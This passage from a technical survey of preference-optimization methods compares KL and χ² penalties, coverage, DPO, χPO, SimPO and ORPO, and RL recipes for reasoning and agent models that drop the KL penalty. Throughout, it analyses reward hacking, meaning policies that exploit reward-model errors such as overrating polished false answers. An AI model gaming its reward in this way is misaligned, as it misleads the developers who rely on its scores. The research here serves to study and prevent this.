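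It is uncertain which of the two a language model resembles. The robot policies predicted continuous movements from a small number of demonstrations, while language models spread probability over tens of thousands of tokens after training on vast amounts of text. Mixtral did give some probability to a silent teacher, which favors Cohen and colleagues. But their theorem assumes that the imitator gives non-negligible probability to every short program for what happens after a new event, including programs that search for reward-maximizing plans, and an experiment with empty messages can't establish that a language model does this.

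## When do the preference data cover enough?

Preference data cover enough when labelers have judged many responses like those the trained policy will give. A reward model's scores are reliable for such responses but are extrapolations for all others. KL divergence is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved from the labeled responses. The coverage coefficient is a better one, and theorists have used it to argue that a KL penalty is too weak when the data are fixed.

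### Measuring coverage

Suppose labelers compared responses sampled from the reference policy. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C = average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's own responses

C is the average of the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses drawn from π, and KL is the average of that ratio's logarithm. C equals 1 plus the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the sum over responses of (π(y) − π_ref(y))²/π_ref(y). If the two policies are identical, C is 1.

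Because the KL uses a logarithm, it can be small even when C is very large. Suppose the reference gives a certain kind of response once in a million tries, and training raises that to 10% without changing the proportions of the rest. The KL is only about 1.1 nats, but C is about 10,000. If the reference gave the response once in a billion tries, the KL would be 1.7 nats and C would be 10 million. Either way, a dataset of 100,000 comparisons would probably contain no such response.

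C also limits the reward model's error on the new policy's responses. If the root-mean-square error on the reference's responses is ε, the average error on the policy's responses is at most √C · ε. With ε = 0.1 and C = 10,000, this bound is 10. The error reaches the bound when the reward model scores every response correctly except the one-in-a-million response, which it overrates by 100.

### One good policy or every policy

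In the earlier three-response example, the reference gave the mediocre, good and false answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. A policy that always gives the good answer has a C of 3.4, and one that always gives the false answer has a C of 100.

A training method needs only *single-policy coverage* if the number of labels it requires depends on the C of the good policy that developers hope to match, here 3.4. It needs *all-policy coverage* if that number depends on the largest C of any policy that training might produce, here 100. For a language model, the largest C is enormous because the model could learn to produce almost any string.

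A method that relies on single-policy coverage generally needs pessimism, which means scoring a response lower the less information the data provide about it. With enough labels, a method with a single-policy guarantee can't end much below the reference, because the reference's own C is 1. This guarantee is close to the quality standard.

### Why KL is too weak when the data are fixed

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that overoptimization in offline training comes partly from existing algorithms, which don't make full use of their data. The reward model's error under the trained policy can reach √C · ε, and a χ² penalty subtracts about β · C. Because C grows faster than its square root, the error minus the penalty never exceeds ε²/(4β), however far the policy drifts. A KL penalty provides no such limit, since KL can stay near 1 nat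 while C reaches the millions.

Their example has a single prompt and four responses, and the table works through it for 1,000 comparisons. One rare response is excellent and another is worthless, but there is a 14% chance that the data contain neither. In that case, the data can't distinguish the true reward from one that swaps the two responses' values, and the table assumes that training picks the wrong reward. Both penalties use β = 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.032.

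| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Reference | KL penalty | χPO penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent, common | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.01% | 99.2% |
| Excellent, rare | 1 | 0 | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
| Worthless, rare | 0 | 1 | 0.05% | 99.99% | 0.8% |
| Worthless, common | 0 | 0 | 49.9% | 0% | 0% |

The average true reward is 0.25 for the reference policy, almost zero with the KL penalty, and 0.496 with the penalty of χPO, the method Huang and colleagues propose.

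Raising β to 0.15 would bring the KL-penalized policy's average true reward here up to 0.47. But a penalty that strong also keeps a policy from learning small differences in reward on other prompts. Huang and colleagues add a second prompt to prove that, whatever β the developer chooses, the KL-penalized policy's shortfall can shrink as slowly as 1/log n, where n is the number of comparisons. χPO's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million halves 1/log n but divides 1/√n by about 32.

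### χPO changes one line of DPO

Let z be the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) for a response. DPO's loss uses log z for the chosen and rejected responses. χPO uses z + log z:

−log σ( β · [z + log z](chosen) − β · [z + log z](rejected) )

It also clips the difference inside σ to a fixed range. The added z comes from a χ² penalty, just as log z comes from the KL penalty. The logarithm is still needed because a χ² penalty alone can make some probabilities exactly zero, which breaks the formula that expresses the reward in terms of the policy.

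The change greatly reduces how much training can raise a response's probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy can make a response at most 11 times as likely as under the reference policy, compared with about 22,000 times under a KL penalty.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen β, χPO's true reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most order √(C/n), where C is calculated for the comparison policy. This single-policy guarantee requires that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the network can represent the ideal penalized policy, that training minimizes the loss, and that the rewards implied by the policies stay within a known range. If people's preferences don't come from any underlying score (they might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A), no offline method can have a single-policy guarantee, however much data it uses.

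The theorem is also hard to use for deciding how many labels to collect. The bound contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the true reward. When R is 5, this factor is about 22,000. The best β depends on the coverage of a policy nobody has found yet, and Huang and colleagues don't know how to choose β from data.

Their experiment used Pythia 1B on the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

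| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO held up far better under long training and a small β. At the standard settings in the first row, though, the two methods are too close to separate, so the evidence is for robustness to bad settings rather than for a better best model. χPO also kept the policy much closer to the reference at the same β, so part of its advantage may simply come from a stronger penalty. And it still lost 8 points by the fourth pass at β = 0.05.

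### A supervised loss doesn't supply the missing pessimism

A popular alternative adds a supervised loss to DPO to keep the reference's responses likely under the policy. Its guarantee starts from the pessimistic problem of finding the policy that does best under the worst reward function the data allow. To get a simple loss, the derivation swaps the order of the maximization over policies and the minimization over reward functions. The swap is valid if any weighted average of two allowed reward functions is also allowed, which isn't generally true of neural networks of a fixed size.

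Huang and colleagues show that the method can fail in their four-response example. The policy that favors the excellent response and the policy that favors the worthless one swap the probabilities of the two rare responses. The reference gives both responses the same probability, so the supervised loss is the same for both policies and can't break the tie. The proof relies on there being only two policies to choose from and on the tie being broken in favor of the worse one. It rules out a general guarantee, but a supervised loss may still help in practice.

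### Correlated proxies

The χ² divergence also gives a guarantee for online RL, where the proxy can be any flawed reward. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the fact that designers pick a proxy because it tracks what they want in familiar situations. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has correlation r > 0 with the true reward across the reference policy's behavior. Reward hacking then means that optimizing the proxy leads to lower true reward than the reference policy achieves, which fails the quality standard.

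Let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations of the proxy under the reference. The gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is at least

(1/r) · ( g − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder. A policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ² standard deviations, so any proxy gain beyond what the remainder can contribute must come from true reward. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. But for the policy that raised a response's probability from one in a million to 10%, the formula guarantees a gain in true reward only if the proxy rises by more than 60 standard deviations.

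Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train directly against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their bound on the gain is

r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

In the same example, the new bound guarantees an improvement of 0.46 instead of 0.375. Both bounds turn positive at the same proxy gain, so the new one certifies larger improvements but no additional policies as safe. In five test environments, the new method had better worst-case reward than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

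In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward. The median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with a χ² penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty, 16.37 for the reference and 9.16 with no penalty. Using either penalty therefore mattered far more than the choice between them, at least when the researchers picked the best coefficient for each. They didn't include an unpenalized run that stopped early as a baseline.

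For agents that take many steps, it matters more whether the penalty compares only the policies' actions or also the situations they reach. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Penalizing divergence in actions alone, even with χ², didn't improve on the reference, but penalizing divergence in situations and actions together did. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt.

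### What a KL penalty still provides

An online KL penalty has an advantage over DPO's implicit one. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) compare DPO with RL that samples fresh responses and scores them with a fixed reward model, without new labels. Because DPO's loss doesn't limit the probability of responses outside the dataset, a policy can fit the data well and still have an infinite KL from the reference. They prove that DPO needs the reference to cover every possible policy.

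Online RL computes the KL penalty on the policy's own outputs. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective must score at least as well on it as the reference does, so its KL from the reference can't exceed the range of the learned rewards divided by β. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the limit is 10 nats. The reference then has to cover only the policies within that limit. Song and colleagues acknowledge that probability ratios can still be exponentially large there, so they have to assume that coverage is reasonably good. They suspect that KL is too weak to give a single-policy guarantee, which agrees with Huang and colleagues.

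HyPO, a hybrid method, keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty on fresh, unlabeled responses. On the Reddit summaries, it raised the win rate of Pythia 1.4B from 42.2% to 46.4% and cut the KL by 40%. For Pythia 2.8B, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL by 29%. Developers who use DPO can get some protection this way without collecting more labels, though sampling during training takes more computation.

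A KL penalty can also reduce the number of labels a learner needs. Standard analyses require on the order of 1/δ² labels to learn a policy whose value is within δ of the best. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) prove in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that on the order of 1/(βδ) can be enough for the penalized objective when δ is small. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, and ignoring constants, that is 10,000 labels instead of a million. Fewer labels are needed because the penalized objective is curved near its peak, so a reward error of size e lowers it by about e²/β instead of e.

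This saving concerns how quickly a learner finds the best *penalized* policy, which may have less true reward than an unpenalized one, so it doesn't show that training at β = 0 needs more labels to reach a given true reward. The saving also shrinks as β falls and disappears once β is as small as δ.

KL's weakness offline can also be fixed in theory. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps the KL penalty and adds pessimism by subtracting an estimate of uncertainty from each reward. This achieves the 1/(βδ) rate with single-policy coverage, but for language models, developers can only approximate that uncertainty. Penalties such as χ² reach a similar rate without the subtraction or any coverage condition. Again, each penalty is judged on its own objective, so we can't tell from the rates which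 penalty produces more true reward.

### Fresh labels on the policy's own responses

Labeling the trained policy's responses addresses the lack of coverage directly. In the three-response example, 1,000 responses from the reference would include about 10 false answers, while 1,000 from the policy trained at β = 0.5 would include about 590. Because the policy exploits the reward model's error, labeling its responses would provide the evidence needed to correct the reward model, but only if labelers notice that the polished answer is false.

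Even one additional round of labeling can help a great deal. The *Sharp Analysis* paper describes a scheme that labels enough of the reference's responses to train a rough intermediate policy, then labels that policy's responses. The scheme needs about D²/β² + 1/(βδ) labels, where D² measures how much larger the squared reward error can be on some response than its average over the reference's responses. With D² = 100 and the values above, that is 20,000 labels. If poor coverage instead multiplied the number of labels, as in earlier analyses, the scheme would need a million.

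*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes repeated rounds of DPO with new labels each round. Each round moves the policy closer to the target, so the next batch contains more of the responses that matter. If each batch is large enough, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round. A learner restricted to the reference's responses needs four times as many labels to halve its error. The proof assumes a simple type of policy and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The target is still the best KL-penalized policy, and every round keeps the original reference in the loss, so the theorem supports collecting fresh labels but doesn't show that they make the KL penalty unnecessary.

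In practice, fresh labels reduce overoptimization but don't eliminate it. Wolf and colleagues still found a small amount after their fourth round, no matter how they combined the data, the reward models and the policies.

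## How do methods without a reference model work?

Reference-free methods learn from fixed preference pairs, as DPO does, but they use a constant margin or a supervised loss in place of DPO's reference model. The best known, SimPO, beat DPO on chat benchmarks in 2024, but it lowered the starting model's math scores. These methods are stable largely because developers train briefly, on fixed data, and at small learning rates. A closely related objective often fails when the policy generates the responses it trains on.

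### A margin or a supervised loss

Rearranging the DPO loss separates the policy from the reference:

−log σ( β · log[π(chosen)/π(rejected)] − β · log[π_ref(chosen)/π_ref(rejected)] )

The reference term stays constant during training, so it acts as a margin that the policy has to exceed, with a different value for each pair. When the reference model assigns a higher probability to the rejected response, the margin is negative, and DPO can reach a low loss while the policy still assigns a higher probability to that response too.

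This happens often. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Mistral 7B with DPO at β = 0.1. The reward implied by the policy-to-reference ratio ranked 71.8% of held-out pairs correctly, but the model itself gave the chosen response the higher probability in only 49.5%. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, considered this mismatch a flaw, because a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities alone. Their loss uses those probabilities directly:

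−log σ( (β/|chosen|) · log π(chosen) − (β/|rejected|) · log π(rejected) − γ )

|chosen| and |rejected| are the lengths of the responses in tokens, and γ is a margin that is the same for every pair. β only scales the log-probabilities and is usually 2 to 2.5. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.8 for the chosen response and −1.0 for the rejected one. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the expression inside σ is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and the loss is 1.04. Without the margin, the loss would be 0.51.

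Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, also dropped the separate supervised stage. They had noticed that fine-tuning a model on chosen responses made the rejected ones more likely as well, so they added a mild penalty:

−log p(chosen) − λ · log σ( log[odds(chosen)/odds(rejected)] )

In ORPO's loss, p is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, and the odds are p/(1 − p). If p is 0.4 for the chosen response and 0.3 for the rejected one, the supervised term pushes log p(chosen) up with a strength of 1. The odds term, weighted by λ = 0.1, adds only 0.065 to that push and pushes log p(rejected) down with a strength of 0.056. ORPO is therefore mostly supervised training, and it anchors the policy to the chosen responses in the dataset instead of to an earlier model.

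### SimPO against DPO in 2024

Meng and colleagues compared the methods on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The "Base" runs started from models they had fine-tuned themselves, and the "Instruct" runs started from released chat models. They tuned each method separately and trained for one pass over the data. The chat score is the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for response length, and the math score is accuracy on GSM8K.

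| Starting model | Test | Start | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | Chat | 8.4% | 15.1% | 21.5% | 14.7% |
| Mistral Base | Math | 28.1% | 21.8% | 22.2% | 42.2% |
| Mistral Instruct | Chat | 17.1% | 26.8% | 32.1% | 24.5% |
| Mistral Instruct | Math | 40.5% | 40.3% | 35.3% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3 Base | Chat | 6.2% | 18.2% | 22.0% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3 Base | Math | 46.3% | 38.7% | 31.5% | 50.0% |
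| Llama 3 Instruct | Chat | 26.0% | 40.3% | 44.7% | 28.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Math | 68.7% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 64.6% |

SimPO had the best chat score every time, but it lost math ability in all four settings and scored below DPO on math in two. Both methods failed the retention standard on math. General knowledge, measured by the MMLU benchmark, barely changed.

Meng and colleagues think ORPO's supervised loss protected its math scores. When they added a supervised loss to SimPO in a later Llama 3 Instruct run, GSM8K accuracy rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, but the chat win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. They also say that SimPO doesn't explicitly address safety or honesty, and that their preference data focused on helpfulness.

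Better data and better tuning both narrowed the gaps. When Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model to choose the training pairs, DPO and SimPO tied at 47.5% without length correction, though SimPO still led by 5.5 points with it. ORPO originally looked better than DPO partly because it was compared with Zephyr, a DPO model trained at β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues lowered β to 0.01 and got 16.3% from DPO, compared with 14.7% for ORPO in a similar setting.

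### Reward plus entropy

SimPO began as an empirical recipe. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün derive its core from an objective that replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, building on an equivalence that Liu and colleagues had proved. Entropy, H(π), is the average of −log π(y) over the policy's own responses, and the objective is

expected r(x, y) + α · H(π)

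where α sets the size of the bonus. This is a KL penalty in disguise. If a reference gives each of N possible responses a probability of 1/N, the policy's KL divergence from it is log N − H(π). Since log N is constant, rewarding entropy is the same as penalizing KL from a uniform reference. The formula for the best penalized policy then has no reference in it:

π*(y) = exp(r(y)/α) / Z

The remaining steps match DPO's derivation: solving for the reward and putting it into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels Z, leaving

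−log σ( α · log π(chosen) − α · log π(rejected) )

In Bayesian terms, a uniform prior treats every string as equally plausible before the reward is applied. In the earlier three-response example, a uniform prior at a strength of 1 raises the false answer's share from 12% to 84% and cuts the mean true reward from 1.35 to 0.27. Real text is harder because almost all strings are gibberish. If one 100-token string in 10^200 made sense, the sensible strings would have to score 460 points higher than gibberish at α = 1 to get half the probability. In practice, training starts from a fine-tuned model and stops far short of this optimum.

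The derivation doesn't produce SimPO's length normalization or its margin, which Çağatan and Akgün describe as empirical additions, but SimPO needs both to perform well. In the Mistral Base setting, removing the margin lowered the chat score from 21.5% to 16.8%. Removing length normalization instead lowered it to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%, and the model wrote long, repetitive responses. Liu and colleagues tested the bare derived loss on Mistral 7B and got 12.8%, compared with 16.3% for DPO, with responses twice as long. The theory therefore justifies a loss that does worse than DPO. ORPO has even less theoretical support. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) notes that its odds term doesn't come from an RL objective in the way DPO's reward does.

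### The entropy objective online

Çağatan and Akgün then tested the entropy objective in online RL. Pythia models summarized Reddit posts, and a reward model scored the summaries. The researchers divided the entropy bonus by response length so that a policy couldn't increase the bonus just by writing longer summaries. They tried six nonzero bonus strengths, from 0.01 to 0.5, and compared the results with a KL penalty at β = 0.05.

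| Model | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy, 10⁻⁶ | Entropy, 10⁻⁷ | Entropy, 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Stable | Overoptimized | Stable | Not tested |
| Pythia 2.8B | Stable | Overoptimized | Overoptimized | Overoptimized |
| Pythia 6.9B | Stable | Overoptimized | Stable | Not tested |

The entropy bonus did not stabilize the good runs. At the lower learning rate, the 1B model improved on its SFT model about as much without the bonus as with it. The bonus shrank over time in stable runs and grew in overoptimized ones. Unlike a KL penalty, which pulls a drifting policy back toward the reference model, an entropy bonus rewards the policy more for responses to which it gives low probability.

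Tighter clipping didn't help either. The 2.8B model still overoptimized with a clip range of 0.0001, compared with the usual 0.2. Penalizing entropy instead of rewarding it stabilized the 1B model at 10⁻⁶ for two of the six penalty strengths, but none worked for the 2.8B model.

Each configuration ran only once, so the unusual behavior of the 2.8B model may be partly chance. The failures at 10⁻⁶ are less likely to be chance, because they occurred at every model size. They show that entropy is a poor substitute for a reference. Training at β = 0 does not always fail, however, since the 1B run with neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus passed the quality standard.

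### What holds the offline methods in place

Training on fixed data is one safeguard, because the model can't learn by trial and error against a reward model. Meng and colleagues suggest that models trained with SimPO stay fairly close to their starting point because of small learning rates (3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ in their experiments), varied preference data, and the tendency of language models to learn from new data without forgetting much. However, they measured KL on the chosen responses in a held-out dataset, which can miss drift toward text that no dataset contains. They found no collapse in well-tuned runs but warn that a model trained with SimPO could, in principle, reach a low loss and still degenerate.

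SimPO's performance depends heavily on the learning rate. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia 1B offline with SimPO. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is known to work for DPO, the model overoptimized at every margin they tried, including zero, and larger margins made the problem worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO worked well.

SimPO needs more care than DPO, probably because its loss does less to stop the policy from widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses. In the Mistral Base run, with β at 2 and γ at 1.6, the weight on a pair's gradient falls to half its maximum only when the chosen response is 0.8 nats per token more likely than the rejected one. For two 200-token responses, that is a total gap of 160 nats. DPO's weight starts at half its maximum, and at β = 0.1 it falls to 5% once the policy has widened the gap by 30 nats relative to the reference. A developer using SimPO therefore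 has to limit the run in other ways.

Çağatan and Akgün suggest that in offline training the reference model may mainly supply a bounded margin, which a constant can replace. When they trained Pythia 1B with DPO, the reference's log-ratio between chosen and rejected responses stayed in a narrow range. But they plotted batch averages, which hide differences between pairs. They also acknowledge that a constant margin can't adapt to easy and hard examples.

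The starting model matters too. In *ECHO* (2026), a base model trained with SimPO, without supervised fine-tuning first, produced strings of unrelated words that standard repetition counts failed to detect. A reward model scored the original base model's text higher than the SimPO model's on about nine in ten prompts. Skipping supervised fine-tuning can't fully explain this failure, because DPO at β = 0.1, starting from the same base model, beat that model on about two thirds of prompts.

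### When preferred responses lose probability

Both DPO and SimPO can lower their loss while making the chosen response less likely, because each loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose both responses start with a log-probability of −100, and training lowers the chosen one to −110 and the rejected one to −130. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the chosen response is now about 22,000 times less likely. The lost probability goes to other responses, which labelers may never have seen.

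*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the drop in the likelihood of chosen responses during training likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability moves to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning. Catastrophic displacement can occur even when training on a single prompt with one-token responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that after DPO the likelihood of chosen responses also falls sharply on test data. DPO uses a reference model, so having one evidently doesn't prevent the problem.

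A model can improve even as it assigns somewhat less probability to the chosen responses. As Meng and colleagues raised SimPO's margin, the average likelihood of chosen responses fell, while chat quality first improved and then declined. Çağatan and Akgün saw extreme drops in the SimPO runs that overoptimized. Logging this likelihood takes little compute, and if it falls steeply, a developer has reason to sample from the policy and check which responses became more likely.

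Math may be especially vulnerable because the two responses in a pair may differ by a single token, so lowering one's probability tends to lower the other's. Meng and colleagues suggest this may explain the drops in GSM8K scores.

The usual way to keep the probability of the chosen responses from falling is to add a supervised loss on them, as ORPO does. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) makes supervised fine-tuning a constraint on DPO, to preserve or raise that probability. A supervised loss addresses the displacement directly, but adding one lowered SimPO's chat score by 12 points, and Huang and colleagues' counterexample shows that it can't guarantee a good policy.

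### How strong should DPO's reference be?

DPO often works best with a weaker KL penalty than usual, but small errors in setting it can hurt performance. Liu and colleagues varied β, which controls the penalty's strength, on two 7-billion-parameter models and measured length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 9.4% |
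| 0.05 | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 10.5% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 7.9% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | Degenerate text |

Halving β from its best value left Tulu 2 worse than before training, which fails the quality standard. At small β, the probabilities of a few tokens changed enormously. The probability of the token that ends a response fell the most, so responses became longer.

Liu and colleagues also tried stronger models as the reference. Mistral 7B rose to 20.3% with Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as its reference, which scored 20.6%. With the much stronger Llama 3 70B, it reached only 15.4%, below the 16.3% it got with its own starting model as the reference. For Tulu 2, by contrast, the Llama 3 reference helped slightly, and the Mistral reference left the model worse than before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference has to resemble the model in training. The best β with a well-matched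 reference was 1, where the loss strongly pushes the policy's relative probabilities toward the reference's. Since Mistral 7B ended no better than its reference, some of the gain may be imitation.

In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe the reference model as a way of weighting the data. Each pair's weight in the gradient is σ(reference margin − policy margin), which is 0.5 for every pair when the two models start out identical. Their method trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then uses it as the reference for a DPO run that starts again from the original model. This raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 2.5 points on average, which they attribute to more weight on pairs the model can learn. Like any reset of the reference, it also lets the policy move further from the original model, here as much as halving β would. But they tuned β for every method, so this probably doesn't explain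 the whole gain.

A reference can also be too narrow. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) studies references made by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one and tends to remove rare behaviors. Suppose such a reference makes the chosen response 22,000 times less likely than the rejected one. By the time DPO has made the two equally likely, the pair's gradient weight has fallen to 27% of its maximum at β = 0.1, and to 0.005% at β = 1. A large β can therefore stop training before the policy prefers the better response. In experiments with small SmolLM2 models, preference training before distillation gave higher rewards than the reverse order. SimPO avoids this particular problem because its margin is the same for every pair.

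DPO remains common in open recipes. Pan and colleagues reported in 2025 that many popular open models, including Qwen2.5, used it in post-training. *RbtAct* (2026), which trains a model to write useful feedback on research papers, combines DPO, a fixed SFT reference and a small supervised loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that dropping the reference saves 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory for a 70-billion-parameter model, but warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO in aggressive training. The memory saving is a weak reason to switch because, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, DPO can match SimPO's memory use if the code runs the reference model separately from the main training.

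## Why did reasoning and agent models drop the penalty?

Developers dropped the penalty mainly because it slowed learning and because they trusted automatic checks more than reward models. Runs without it still sometimes collapse, often because training becomes numerically unstable rather than because the policy exploits its reward. Dropping the penalty has worked for math and terminal tasks, where a program can test the result. This success is much weaker evidence for dropping it in preference optimization, because no program can check preferences.

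### Who dropped it and who kept it

Many reasoning recipes had dropped the penalty by 2025. DAPO, a widely copied one, left it out because a model that learns to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. Dr. GRPO left it out to save memory, and because a fixed rule for scoring answers, unlike a reward model, doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes. Lambert reports that the penalty is now disappearing from agent training too. GLM-5's developers removed it from their large open-weight model "to accelerate RL improvement".

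Accounts of the Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, seem to disagree about whether training uses a reference policy, but the difference is mostly in wording. Lambert says that the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. *Kimi K1.5 Technical Report* (Jiaqi, 2025), a set of notes on the report of that name, derives the training method from an objective with a reference model. Xu, Lu and colleagues say that K1.5 and K2 both use this method, policy mirror descent, and that it amounts to more than a KL penalty toward a moving reference. The reference in that objective is the current policy, which changes at every iteration, so it limits each update but never pulls the model back toward its starting point.

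DeepSeek's R1-Zero kept a small KL penalty and updated its reference model during training. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did the same in the first stage of training a trillion-parameter reasoning model, with a coefficient ten times smaller. They then fine-tuned the base model on short correct solutions from that stage and continued RL without the penalty, because they thought it would needlessly restrict exploration. During the first stage without the penalty, accuracy on the 2026 AIME, a math competition, rose from 88.1% to 92.5%. But they also changed how the loss treats long responses, so removing the penalty may not explain the gain.

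Agent recipes also differ. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that work through a computer's command line and keeps the KL penalty coefficient β at 0 throughout. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, starts with a small penalty and phases it out.

Some researchers still get strong results with a KL term. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang et al., 2026) combines a corrected KL term with a reference model that is updated during training and a cap on importance weights (the ratios that correct for samples from an older policy). This method scored up to 6 points higher than DAPO on AIME problems. Because it changes several things at once, the result shows only that a KL term is compatible with strong reasoning.

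| Recipe | KL penalty toward a reference | Account from |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.001, new reference every 400 steps | DeepSeek |
| DAPO and Dr. GRPO | None | Their designers |
| Kimi K1.5 | Only toward the current policy | Jiaqi |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | None | Lambert |
| GLM-5 | None | Lambert |
| Ring-Zero, first stage | 0.0001, new reference every 400 steps | Tang and colleagues |
| Ring-Zero, later stages | None | Tang and colleagues |
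| ReToolSQL | 0.005 until step 40, 0.001 until step 80, then none | *ReToolSQL* |
| Tmax | None | Ivison and colleagues |
| RPG | Kept, with an updated reference | Zhang et al. |

### The case for leaving it out

Unlike a reward model, a program that compares a final number with the known answer doesn't become less reliable as the policy drifts, however unusual the reasoning. Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to overoptimization. Some errors in the check also seem tolerable. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) cites a study in which noise in up to 20% of verdicts left validation reward within one point of that from clean training.

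The other common arguments concern the penalty's drawbacks rather than the safety of removing it. One is that a reasoning model has to move far from its reference. A base model rarely writes out a long derivation, so training must make such text far more likely, and long responses accumulate KL. Suppose a policy differs from its reference by an average of 0.01 nats per token. A 1,000-token response then contributes 10 nats, and a 64,000-token response, the longest that Tang and colleagues allowed in their first stage, contributes 640. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common β with verifiable rewards. At that value, the standard penalty would subtract 0.4 for the short response and 25.6 for the long one, when a correct answer earns 1. With Tang and colleagues' β of 0.0001, it would subtract only 0.064 for the long one.

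How much a given β hinders training also depends on how the algorithm scales rewards. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* tested a very strong penalty, β = 1, on small models. A run that combined this penalty with dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards, as GRPO does, needed about as many successful groups of attempts as a run with neither. This fits the earlier suggestion that the division weakens the penalty relative to the reward.

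The penalty's simplest drawback is the memory needed for the reference model. At two bytes per parameter, the reference model's weights take up 18 gigabytes for a 9-billion-parameter model and 2 terabytes for a trillion-parameter one. Tang and colleagues still used the penalty in their first stage because runs on a smaller model crashed without it.

### Tmax: milder collapse, lower reward

Ivison and colleagues built 13,565 tasks in which an agent runs commands and tests score the result. They trained Qwen models without a KL penalty (β = 0) for 500 steps, evaluated them every 100 steps, and kept the checkpoint that scored highest on Terminal-Bench Lite, a separate set of terminal tasks. The 9-billion-parameter model improved from 49.4% to 65.6% on that benchmark and from 20.5% to 29.6% on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Its accuracy on AIME problems with access to a terminal also rose, from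 72.2% to 93.3%, so training without the penalty did not harm its ability to solve them.

Lambert, a co-author, says in the lecture that the team measured the effect of a small penalty. It made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they chose β = 0. The lecture gives no figures, so we can't judge whether they gave up a lot of stability for a little reward or the reverse.

Dropping the penalty makes sense given what was causing the collapses. Runs often failed after about 300 steps, and three changes helped: higher numerical precision in the model's final layer, larger groups of attempts per task, and more reliable infrastructure for running the agents' commands. With the infrastructure fixed, a run that would have collapsed at step 300 could train smoothly to step 1,000. According to Lambert, training was stable when agents took fewer than 5 turns and grew more unstable beyond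 10.

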